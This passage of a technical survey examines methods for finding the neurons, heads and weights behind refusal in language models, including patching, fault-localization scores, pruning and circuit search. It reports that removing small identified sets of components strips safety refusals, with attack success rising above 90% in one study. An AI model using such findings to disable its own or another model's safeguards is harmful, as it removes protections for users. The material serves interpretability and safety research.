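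Zhang and Nanda measured how much the method of corruption matters. One of their tasks used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. They corrupted the prompt either by changing the last two digits of the first year to 01 or by adding noise to the token vector for those digits. They restored each attention head in turn and averaged the results over 300 prompts.

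They describe the two resulting sets of heads as mostly disjoint, though the sets share two or three heads under each scoring method. With the logit difference, for example, swapping digits identified five heads and adding noise identified eight, with three in common. The heads found by swapping digits agreed better with earlier, more detailed studies of the task.

Results on a second task suggest that noise can mislead because it disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and previous work had identified heads that copy the right name. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Under noise, they split it between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them brought the logit difference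 back to 1.04 when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with a name swapped, but only to 0.49 under noise.

The choice of corrupted word mattered just as much. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed at least two of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, patching found all three with most combinations of method and score. A list of refusal heads likewise depends on the prompt pairs used to find them.

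### Patching between a safety-trained model and its earlier version

The two runs can also come from two models given the same prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* to investigate which neurons account for the effect of safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then used direct preference optimization to train each model further on pairs of answers in which one was less harmful. Both stages only rescaled activity in the MLP layers and left the original weights unchanged, so the neuron at a given position in a layer kept the same function throughout.

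They ranked neurons by how much safety training had changed their activity. Both versions of the model read the same prompts and the same answers, written by the version without safety training. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference in its activity:

$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a^{\text{after}}_{i,t} - a^{\text{before}}_{i,t}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$, and $T$ is about 40,000 tokens from 200 prompts.

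A large change in a neuron's activity after safety training does not show that the neuron affects safety, so the neurons that changed most were tested by patching. Ordinary patching scores one token, but a harmful answer may take a paragraph to emerge. The patch was therefore repeated for every token. Each time, the safety-trained model ran on the text so far, the chosen neurons' activity was copied into the earlier model, and the earlier model picked the next token, which was added to the text.

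A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores meaning safer answers. Safety improved gradually as they patched more neurons from the top of the ranking. They chose to patch 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The scores below are for 200 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. The last column shows the normalized effect calculated from these scores.

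| Model | Before safety training | Before, with 20,000 neurons patched | After safety training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that the patch recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. For Gemma, that holds only if one compares the final scores directly, 12.6 against 13.6, which counts safety the model already had before patching. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, the patch closed 81%, 82% and 71% of the gap. When they patched the original pretrained models, which had no fine-tuning, it closed 63% to 67% of the gap on BeaverTails.

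The controls support the ranking. Random sets of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no visible effect. Sets of the same size from further down the ranking had rapidly shrinking effects. Five training runs with different random seeds gave lists that overlapped by more than 95%.

But many of these neurons also affect helpfulness. Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models to be helpful and found that about 15,000 of the top neurons were the same for helpfulness and safety. Copying those neurons' activity from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe, while copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. Both kinds of training change how strongly many of the same neurons fire, but in different ways.

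The design also differs from transplantation because it copies activity rather than weights. The copied values reflect everything that safety training changed in earlier layers, including changes to neurons outside the 20,000. The result therefore shows that activity at these neurons carries most of the effect of the training, but not that the changes to these neurons would be enough to produce that effect by themselves.

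### A patching study of refusal in ten models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, patched individual neurons to study refusal in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and around a million candidate neurons each. That was too many to patch one by one, so the researchers first kept those whose activity best separated harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, which left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model.

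They then ran each model on harmful text requests and replaced one candidate neuron's activity with its average over harmless requests. This corruption with a mean approximates how active the neuron would have been if the request had looked safe. The score was the total probability of first tokens that begin a stock refusal, averaged over 250 requests.

Changing almost any neuron moves that probability slightly. To measure how much movement is normal, Li and colleagues patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list. They confirmed a candidate only if its effect differed significantly from the controls' effects, after correction for the number of tests, and was in the same direction as in the earlier screening. Because other neurons can compensate for a lost one, the researchers ran the search three times, holding all previously confirmed neurons at their harmless averages. The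 first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, about 0.01% of the total. Replacing the activity of all the neurons in a set at once lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests of the same kind, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another collection. On a third set of direct harmful requests, averaged over eight image conditions, the mean drop was 43 points, but it varied widely between models. Refusal fell from 93% to 6% in the smallest model and only from 98.3% to 90.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. Li and colleagues call these neurons the dominant refusal pathway. That description fits the smallest model well, but Qwen3.5-9B still refused nearly as often after the replacement.

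Some of the patch's effect may also be on how the model words a refusal rather than on whether it refuses. The researchers measured the drop in refusals, as classified by a judge model, and divided it by the drop in stock refusal phrases. In the models with the lowest ratios, the patch mostly removed the stock phrases, and the model still refused in other words. A search that scores the first token will favour neurons that control how a refusal begins.

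The same search on harmful images, each paired with a neutral question, confirmed no more than nine neurons in any model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the single neuron it found lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images from the collection used in the search, but did not lower it on images from a different collection. That neuron probably responds to some feature of the first collection and not to harm in general.

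In Gemma-4-31B, the search found no image neurons, though the model refused more than 90% of the time on that collection. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of images is spread across many neurons. But OR pairs would give the same result, since the search corrupts only one neuron at a time. The repeated rounds could not have helped, because they work by silencing neurons found in earlier rounds.

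### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts. Treating each token position separately multiplies the number of runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions for one 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to find how small changes inside the model affect its output.

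The estimate extends the local slope in a straight line. If $F$ is the refusal score and $n$ is a component's activity, the effect of corrupting that component in the clean run is approximately

$$\left(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

If a neuron's activity is 5 on the harmful prompt and 2 on the harmless one, and the slope is 0.4, the estimated fall in the score is 1.2. The forward passes give the two activities, and the backward pass gives every component's slope.

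The linear estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between the two values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimates with exact patching for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large. For one outlying connection, the researchers traced the overestimate to a curve that flattened as the activity moved towards its corrupted value.

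Curvature can also hide an effect, which is worse for a shortlist because nobody goes back to check a component that scored near zero. This happens when a component is saturated. Suppose a head's attention to a word is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, with $x = 6$ on the harmful prompt and $x = -2$ on the harmless one. The attention falls from 0.998 to 0.119. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated fall is only 0.02, less than a fortieth of the true one. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction adds less compute than two extra forward passes.

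They also found that the estimates can miss components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −0.99, shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. To reduce these misses, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This needs one backward pass per layer, or 32 for Llama 3 8B.

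They also recommend running exact patching on the components in order of score, highest first, to remove those that the estimate overrated. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large an undetected effect could be.

### How softmax hides influential attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identified a problem that affects both gradients and exact patching. An attention head scores each earlier token, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of a value from each token. Lowering one token's score therefore raises the weights of the others.

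Suppose three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the experimenter removes the first token's score, softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output is still 1. Removing only the second token's score also leaves the output at 1, because its weight moves to the first token. If the experimenter removes both scores, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0, so the two scores form an OR pair inside a single head.

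The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let $w_j$ be the weight of token $j$, $a_j$ its score, and $g_j$ the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Tokens that carry the same information have equal slopes, so their terms cancel. Only tokens that differ contribute, and those have little weight. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the first score's gradient is $0.49 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 0.0098$, although the two scores together determine nearly the whole output. A refusal head that attends to two equally alarming words in a request could have the same problem. The tested models had an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and the data.

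Their correction raises the softmax temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the product in the formula rises from 0.0098 to 0.042. They combine this with two further corrections. The first holds each layer's rescaling of its input fixed, because the rescaling would otherwise amplify the remaining components when one is removed. The second halves the gradient estimate where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the estimate counts the input's effect twice. For example, if the input is 3 and the quantities are 4 and 5 times as large, their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate before halving is 360.

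The corrected method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark that scores how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's performance, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 1.56 for the best alternative with results for every task. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, the corrected method scored about the same as that alternative. The tasks covered arithmetic, name completion and multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether the improvement extends to refusal.

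The temperature correction also makes the score estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, which exact patching of one attention score would not show. Edin and colleagues assume that a disturbance always reaches all the interacting scores, and they acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models.

### From a ranking to a set

Patching components one at a time, whether exactly or with a gradient approximation, produces a ranking. Taking the top $k$ as the set responsible for refusal assumes that components contribute independently. Suppose two heads duplicate each other, so that patching either or both restores 40% of refusal, while two other heads restore 5% each alone but 90% together. Taking the top two selects the duplicates and misses the pair that restores 90%.

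The effects of patching components separately do not always add up to the effect of patching them together. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers together in a factual-recall task, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. In a pattern-completion task, Wessel (2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*) copied the activity of two groups of heads from a run with ten worked examples into a run with none. Copying both groups raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while copying only the later group raised it to 18%.

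Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why no number of single patches can rule such interactions out. Suppose component $A$ feeds component $B$, with activities $a$ and $b$, and that $B$ normally follows the rule $b = ma + c$. Consider an interaction that contributes

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

to the output, where $a_0$ is $A$'s normal value. When the experimenter patches $A$, $B$ recomputes according to the rule and the second factor is zero. When the experimenter patches $B$, $A$ keeps its normal value and the first factor is zero. The interaction contributes nothing to any single patch, however large it is, and appears only when the experimenter sets both components at once.

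Real components do not follow such a rule exactly, so in practice the interaction is faintly visible. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues compared how strongly it would show up under each design. In 171 of those runs, its mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both components together.

Treating components as independent is sometimes a good approximation, however. Kadu and colleagues tested one well-studied connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small. They changed the upstream head and measured the downstream head's effect again. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They had to patch both heads to learn this, and a search over refusal components would have to test the components it selects in the same way.

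Chen and colleagues tested their selected neurons jointly, so their result doesn't depend on adding up separate effects. Patching fewer of the top-ranked neurons restored less safety, but this doesn't show that 20,000 is the minimum. A smaller set that skips some high-ranking neurons and includes some lower-ranking ones might work as well. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set, only a sufficient one.

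## Spectrum-based fault localization: ranking components from ordinary runs

Unlike activation patching, spectrum-based fault localization needs only a record of ordinary runs. Software engineers developed it to find faults in programs. They run a program on many tests, note which parts run in each test, and first inspect the parts that run mostly when the program fails. To apply it to a language model, a researcher treats the model's components as the parts, prompts as the tests, and refusal, the outcome to explain, as the failure.

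### Scoring the parts of a program

For each part of the program, the engineer sorts the tests into four groups and counts them:

| | Part runs | Part does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails | $e_f$ | $n_f$ |
| Test passes | $e_p$ | $n_p$ |

A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, and the engineer works down the list from the highest score. de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, list ten such formulas. Three of them recur in work on neural networks. With $F = e_f + n_f$ failing tests and $P = e_p + n_p$ passing tests, they are:

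$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{e_f/F}{e_f/F + e_p/P}, \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{F\,(e_f + e_p)}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{e_f^{\,*}}{e_p + n_f}$$

Tarantula scores a part by comparing the share of failing tests in which it runs with the share of passing tests in which it runs. Equal shares give a score of 0.5, and a part that runs only in failing tests gets 1. Ochiai, a formula borrowed from biology, also lowers the score for every failing test in which the part does not run. The star in D* is an exponent the user chooses, such as 2 or 3, and a larger exponent favours parts that run in many failing tests.

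These scores have known weaknesses even in ordinary software. De Souza and colleagues report that a faulty statement in a program's main class can score too low because it runs in every test, including those that pass. Harmless error-handling code can score too high because it runs only after an error. Ties are also common, according to *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021), because parts that always run together have identical counts.

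### DeepFault and later work on neural networks

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied the three formulas to image classifiers, with neurons as the program parts. A neuron counts as run when its activation exceeds a threshold, and a test counts as failed when the network misclassifies the image. DeepFault recorded these events for every hidden neuron, separately for each image class, and selected the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of deeper layers.

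To check the ranking, they took images that the network classified correctly and altered them slightly to increase the activity of the selected neurons. If those neurons contribute to mistakes, these images should cause more errors than images altered to excite random neurons. For three handwritten-digit classifiers with 150 or 160 hidden neurons each, accuracy on the altered images was 13% to 40% with ten neurons selected, depending on the network and formula, compared with 75% to 87% for random neurons.

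The results for photographs were less consistent. On one of the three photo networks, again with ten neurons, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai, 90% with D* and 79% with random selection, so the neurons D* picked did less harm than random ones. Across the three photo networks, D* was not significantly better than random selection.

This experiment goes beyond correlation because it intervenes on the neurons' activity. However, it tests what happens when the neurons are more active than usual, not whether they cause the network's ordinary mistakes. Altering an image also affects many neurons at once. Eniser and colleagues found that images made to excite the top-ranked neurons usually excited the next ones in the ranking too.

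Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that faults spread along pathways and that scoring neurons separately misses this. They first select the neurons in each layer that contribute most to the network's decision, then apply the suspiciousness formulas to those neurons and link the most suspicious ones into paths. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But they also generated test images differently, by exciting the neurons along a path one layer after another. When they used ordinary gradient ascent, as DeepFault does, their method detected only 60.61% of faults. The improvement may therefore come more from the new test images than from a better ranking.

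Other researchers have judged rankings by whether they help to repair a network. In *Arachne* (2019), adjusting weights chosen by their effect on the output and on the training loss often repaired the network, while adjusting randomly chosen weights repaired none. However, a repair can succeed in more than one place. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four tools that look for mistakes in how a network was designed or trained, such as a wrong learning rate. The best average recall (the share of true faults found) was 0.31 when only one known fix counted for each fault, and 0.61 when other fixes that worked equally well also counted. A refusal search has the same difficulty if several sets of components are sufficient.

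### A worked example with refusal

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and answers the other 20. Neuron A is active on most of the refused prompts and few of the answered ones. Neuron B is active on most of both, and neuron C is always active.

| Neuron | Active on refused prompts (of 80) | Active on answered prompts (of 20) | Ochiai | Tarantula | D* with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
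| A | 72 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 31,104 |
| B | 76 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 21,949 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 25,600 |

For neuron A, Ochiai is $72/\sqrt{80 \times 76} = 0.92$, and Tarantula is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82$. All three formulas rank A first. But Ochiai and D* both rank C above B (0.894 against 0.886 for Ochiai), although C's activity carries no information about whether the model will refuse. With an exponent of 5, D* would also rank C above A.

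C scores well because most of the runs are refusals. For a component that is always active, $e_f = F$ and $e_p = P$, so Ochiai reduces to

$$\frac{F}{\sqrt{F(F+P)}} = \sqrt{\frac{F}{F+P}},$$

which is the square root of the refusal rate. If the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts, every always-active neuron would score 0.99. Tarantula gives such neurons 0.5 at any refusal rate.

Ochiai also scores components too low when they handle only some of the refusals. Suppose refusal has two separate routes, with one neuron active on 40 of the 80 refused prompts, another active on the other 40, and neither active when the model answers. Each scores $40/\sqrt{80 \times 40} = 0.71$, well below C, even if together they account for every refusal. Tarantula gives both a score of 1.

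However, Tarantula gives the same top score to a neuron that is active on one refused prompt and no others. Among neurons that fire on five of the 100 prompts at random, about 32% would fire only on refused ones and score 1. In a model with 458,752 neurons, these chance results could fill the top of the list. A researcher could require a minimum number of active runs, or keep only the neurons that score well on two formulas, though the two-formula rule would discard the specialists.

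### When a neuron counts as active

A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron's activation is a number, so the method needs a threshold to decide which neurons count as active. Eniser and colleagues refer to a "predefined threshold" in DeepFault without giving its value. Hashemifar and colleagues criticize DeepFault for needing an arbitrary threshold, but their own algorithm also has one.

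The choice can completely change the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activation is spread evenly between 1 and 5 on the 80 refused prompts, and between 0 and 4 on the 20 answered ones:

| Threshold | Active on refused prompts | Active on answered prompts | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Raising the threshold takes this neuron from uninformative to perfect under Tarantula but cuts its Ochiai score by almost half. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token, so researchers must also decide when it counts as active for a whole prompt. They could count it as active if it exceeds the threshold anywhere in the prompt, but then long prompts would activate more neurons than short ones. Attention heads have no obvious off state, since each one adds something to the residual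 stream at every token.

One way around the problem is to score the activations directly. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) did this for a transformer image classifier. It multiplied each neuron's average activation on misclassified images by a measure of how differently the activation varies on correctly and incorrectly classified ones. It combined the result with Arachne's two scores to select weights, then searched for better values for them. This corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. Arachne does not let the user set how many weights to select, which may explain part of the gap, but *RepTran* also outperformed a version of Arachne that does. The test sets were small, with 8 to 42 misclassified images for each type of error.

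### Related scores used on language models

No published study appears to apply Tarantula, Ochiai or D* to refusal or any other safety behaviour of a language model. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) uses Tarantula with models that control robots, but ranks small cubes of space instead of neurons. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) looks for "buggy neurons" in models that write code, but does so with gradients. Safety researchers have mostly borrowed their scores from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a model smaller.

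Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used a pruning score called SNIP on two Llama 2 chat models. For a single weight $w$, it is

$$I(w) = \text{average of } \left|\,w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\right| \text{ over a set of examples},$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the example's answer. The product is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, so it resembles attribution patching more than a count of active runs.

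They calculated the score twice, on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. A weight can score highly on refusals just because it is necessary for writing English. They therefore excluded any high-ranking refusal weights that also ranked high for ordinary answers. Removing the refusal weights that were left, less than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Without the exclusion, removing the top-ranked refusal weights lowered accuracy to about 35%.

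Guessing would score about 37.5% on those six tests, because half offer two options and half usually offer four. So at 35% the model had lost all measurable ability, and a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two fifths of its margin above guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense could count as a success. The exclusion clearly helps to separate refusal from general ability, but it does not separate them completely.

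The 3% is roughly a blocking set, as defined earlier. It is not a sufficient set, because the researchers deliberately left out weights that refusal shares with other abilities. It also may not be minimal, because ranking weights separately cannot show that all of them, about 200 million in the 7-billion-parameter model, are needed. A later section covers the researchers' test of whether freezing such weights preserves refusal during further training.

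Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights on the opposite side, those that go with unsafe answers. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work alone. They collected a model's own safe and unsafe answers and scored each weight by its size times the activity of the input it reads. They then divided the score on unsafe answers by the score on safe ones:

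$$\frac{|w|\,\lVert x_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}{|w|\,\lVert x_{\text{safe}}\rVert + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If it is small, the weight's size cancels, leaving the ratio of the input's activity on the two kinds of answers. This ratio is very close to Tarantula's score. If $\rho$ is the rate at which a part runs in failing tests divided by its rate in passing tests, Tarantula equals $\rho/(1+\rho)$, which ranks parts in the same order as $\rho$. Because the weight's size cancels, all the weights applied to the same input get nearly the same score, so within a weight matrix the method effectively ranks inputs rather than individual weights.

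Si and colleagues pruned about 3% of the weights in stages, recalculating the scores after each stage. The table gives the results before and after pruning, with usefulness scored out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

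Pruning 3% of Mistral 7B in a single pass worked much worse, leaving 11.2% of answers unsafe and a usefulness score of 2.70. That version also spread the pruning evenly over the whole model, so the difference cannot be attributed to recalculating alone.

The rise in over-refusal makes the idea of an "unsafe ticket" less convincing. After pruning, Mistral 7B refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests also doubled. The pruned weights may have made the model more likely to answer any request, harmful or not. Removing them also doesn't test whether they could produce unsafe answers on their own, as the comparison with lottery tickets implies.

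### Correlation with refusal and its causes

The main objection to all such rankings is that a component can be active when the model refuses without causing the refusal. It may detect a topic that the model often refuses to discuss, while other components determine whether the model refuses. Or it may become active because the model is refusing, like error-handling code that runs only after a failure. Recording activity only on the prompt, before the model starts its answer, excludes consequences of the refusal but not topic detectors.

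Topic detectors are common. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head in Llama 2 7B to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. For more than half of the 1,024 heads, the classifier was over 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the highest accuracy separated refusal from general ability less well than removing the weights chosen by their exclusion method. Far more components evidently carry information about harm than refusal depends on.

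The choice of prompts determines how badly topic detectors distort the ranking. If the researcher adds 100 harmless prompts to the earlier example and the model answers them all, the Ochiai score of the always-active neuron C falls from 0.89 to 0.63, which is an improvement. But a topic detector that is active on every harmful prompt and no harmless one scores 0.89 on Ochiai and 0.86 on Tarantula, even if it has no effect on refusal.

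Using only harmful prompts avoids this, because such a neuron is then active on all of them and Tarantula gives it 0.5. But the researcher depends on the few harmful prompts that the model answers, and these may differ in subject from the ones it refuses. If most of the refused prompts concern weapons and most of the answered ones concern fraud, a neuron that detects weapons will look like neuron A. Some software engineers reduce a similar problem by giving more weight to passing tests that closely resemble a failing one, much as patching uses closely matched prompts.

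When one component predicts an outcome well, many others may too. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a classifier restricted to very few inputs to select neurons that predict when a language model will state something false. These were usually fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with other features. Resampling the data also changed which neurons the classifier selected. The selected neurons could predict false statements, but the data did not show that the behaviour arises in them rather than in others.

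Software researchers have raised the same objection. In *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) call spectrum-based scores "fundamentally associational" and note that they work poorly when several faults are each enough to cause a failure, as in an OR pair. Their alternative gives each part a degree of responsibility, based on the smallest set of parts that includes it and whose members must all change to alter the outcome. In a model whose refusal depends on an OR pair, each member would score 1/2 because the other must change too, while a component that stops refusal when changed alone would score 1. Calculating these scores exactly requires far too many interventions, so they test a sample.

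The usual reply is that a ranking can still serve as a first screen before causal tests, because it takes little compute. Running 100 prompts once gives the counts for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B. Patching each neuron separately on each prompt would take about 46 million runs, while patching only the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons would take 100,000. Li and colleagues screened neurons by activity in this way before patching them.

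This argument is weaker when attribution patching is available, since that also takes few runs. The remaining advantage is that ranking components by activity uses less memory, because it needs no backward pass. Si and colleagues pruned Mistral 7B with 18 GB of GPU memory.

A screen can also discard components that matter. A neuron that is active on every prompt may matter to refusal because other components need its output, but Tarantula would score it 0.5. A backup component that becomes active only after another one fails would be inactive in ordinary runs, so the screen would miss it too. Patching a random sample of the rejected components, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for attribution patching, could show how often the screen discards always-active components that matter. It would still miss the backups, because each is half of an OR pair.

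## Greedy ablation and learned masks

The main weakness of a ranking is that it scores each component separately. Greedy search partly corrects this by retesting the remaining components after each choice, with the earlier choices still in place. A learned mask adjusts all the components at once.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

Forward selection builds a set from nothing:

1. Start with an empty set.
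2. Try adding each remaining component in turn, and record the score each time.
3. Keep the component that gave the best score.
4. Repeat until the set reaches a chosen size or the score reaches the threshold.

A researcher can use greedy search to build a sufficient set by restoring components to an ablated model one at a time, or a blocking set by ablating components of the full model one at a time. Choosing 3 of 1,024 heads this way takes 1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 = 3,069 tests, while testing every triple would take about 178 million.

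Backward elimination starts with all components and removes them. In its thorough form, each round tests the removal of every remaining component and drops the one that matters least. Cutting 1,024 heads to 3 this way takes 524,794 tests, compared with 1,024 for the single pass described earlier.

The two searches can give different answers. In the patching example, two duplicate heads restore 40% of refusal, alone or together, while two partner heads restore 5% each alone but 90% together. We assume that the effects of the two pairs add, up to a maximum of 100%. If forward selection is choosing two heads, it takes one duplicate first. The other duplicate would then add nothing, so the search takes a partner and ends with 45%, half of what the two partners restore together.

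Backward elimination with a threshold of 85% does better. Removing either partner from the full set drops the score to 45%, so the search keeps both. It can remove both duplicates because the partners still restore 90%. It finds the best pair in any testing order because both partners are present from the start. But it has other weaknesses. For example, it can never remove the cancelling pairs described earlier.

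Zong and colleagues chose blocks of layers by forward selection, as a later section describes.

### ACDC: backward elimination on connections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm applies backward elimination to edges, the connections between components. It removes an edge by replacing the value that one component passes to another with the value from a corrupted prompt. This leaves the sending component's other edges unchanged, so the search can show that an attention head matters to one later component but not to another.

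ACDC starts with the whole network and works back from the output towards the input. For each edge $e$, it measures how far the network's predictions move from those of the full model, and removes the edge permanently if

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \delta.$$

Here $H$ is what remains of the network, $D$ is the divergence between its predictions and the full model's, and $\delta$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. On the year-completion task from the discussion of patching, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which an earlier study had found by hand.

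The threshold limits how much divergence each removal can add, but not the total. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the search removes 500 edges that each add 0.009, the divergence reaches 4.5 even though every removal passes the test. So a researcher still has to check the final set against a threshold for the whole behaviour.

ACDC also tends to miss components that oppose the behaviour. In a name-completion task, Conmy and colleagues scored with the logit difference and could not recover the heads known to work against the right answer, since removing such a head improves the score. Scoring with the divergence recovered them only at very small thresholds. A search for refusal components could likewise overlook heads that suppress refusal, because removing them would increase refusal.

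The results depended on other settings too. In one task, the order in which ACDC tested edges changed the outcome. On two small networks built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

The usual complaint is that the search takes too much compute. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) attributes this to the number of forward passes, which grows with the number of edges. Llama 3 8B has about 1.6 million edges if they are counted the same way as for GPT-2 small.

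Gradient estimates take far less compute than ACDC and agree well with it about which edges belong to already mapped circuits. They do much worse when the selected edges have to reproduce the behaviour alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while those from a gradient method kept 2% to 15%. ACDC tests each removal with the earlier removals still in place, so it can account for interactions that separate estimates miss.

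### A guarantee for forward selection

Forward selection is certain to come reasonably close to the best set if the score meets two conditions. The first is that the score is monotone, here in the strict sense that adding a component never lowers it. The second is diminishing returns: a component adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For any $S \subseteq T$ and any component $i$ outside $T$,

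$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

If the empty set scores zero, forward selection then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score for any set of the same size.

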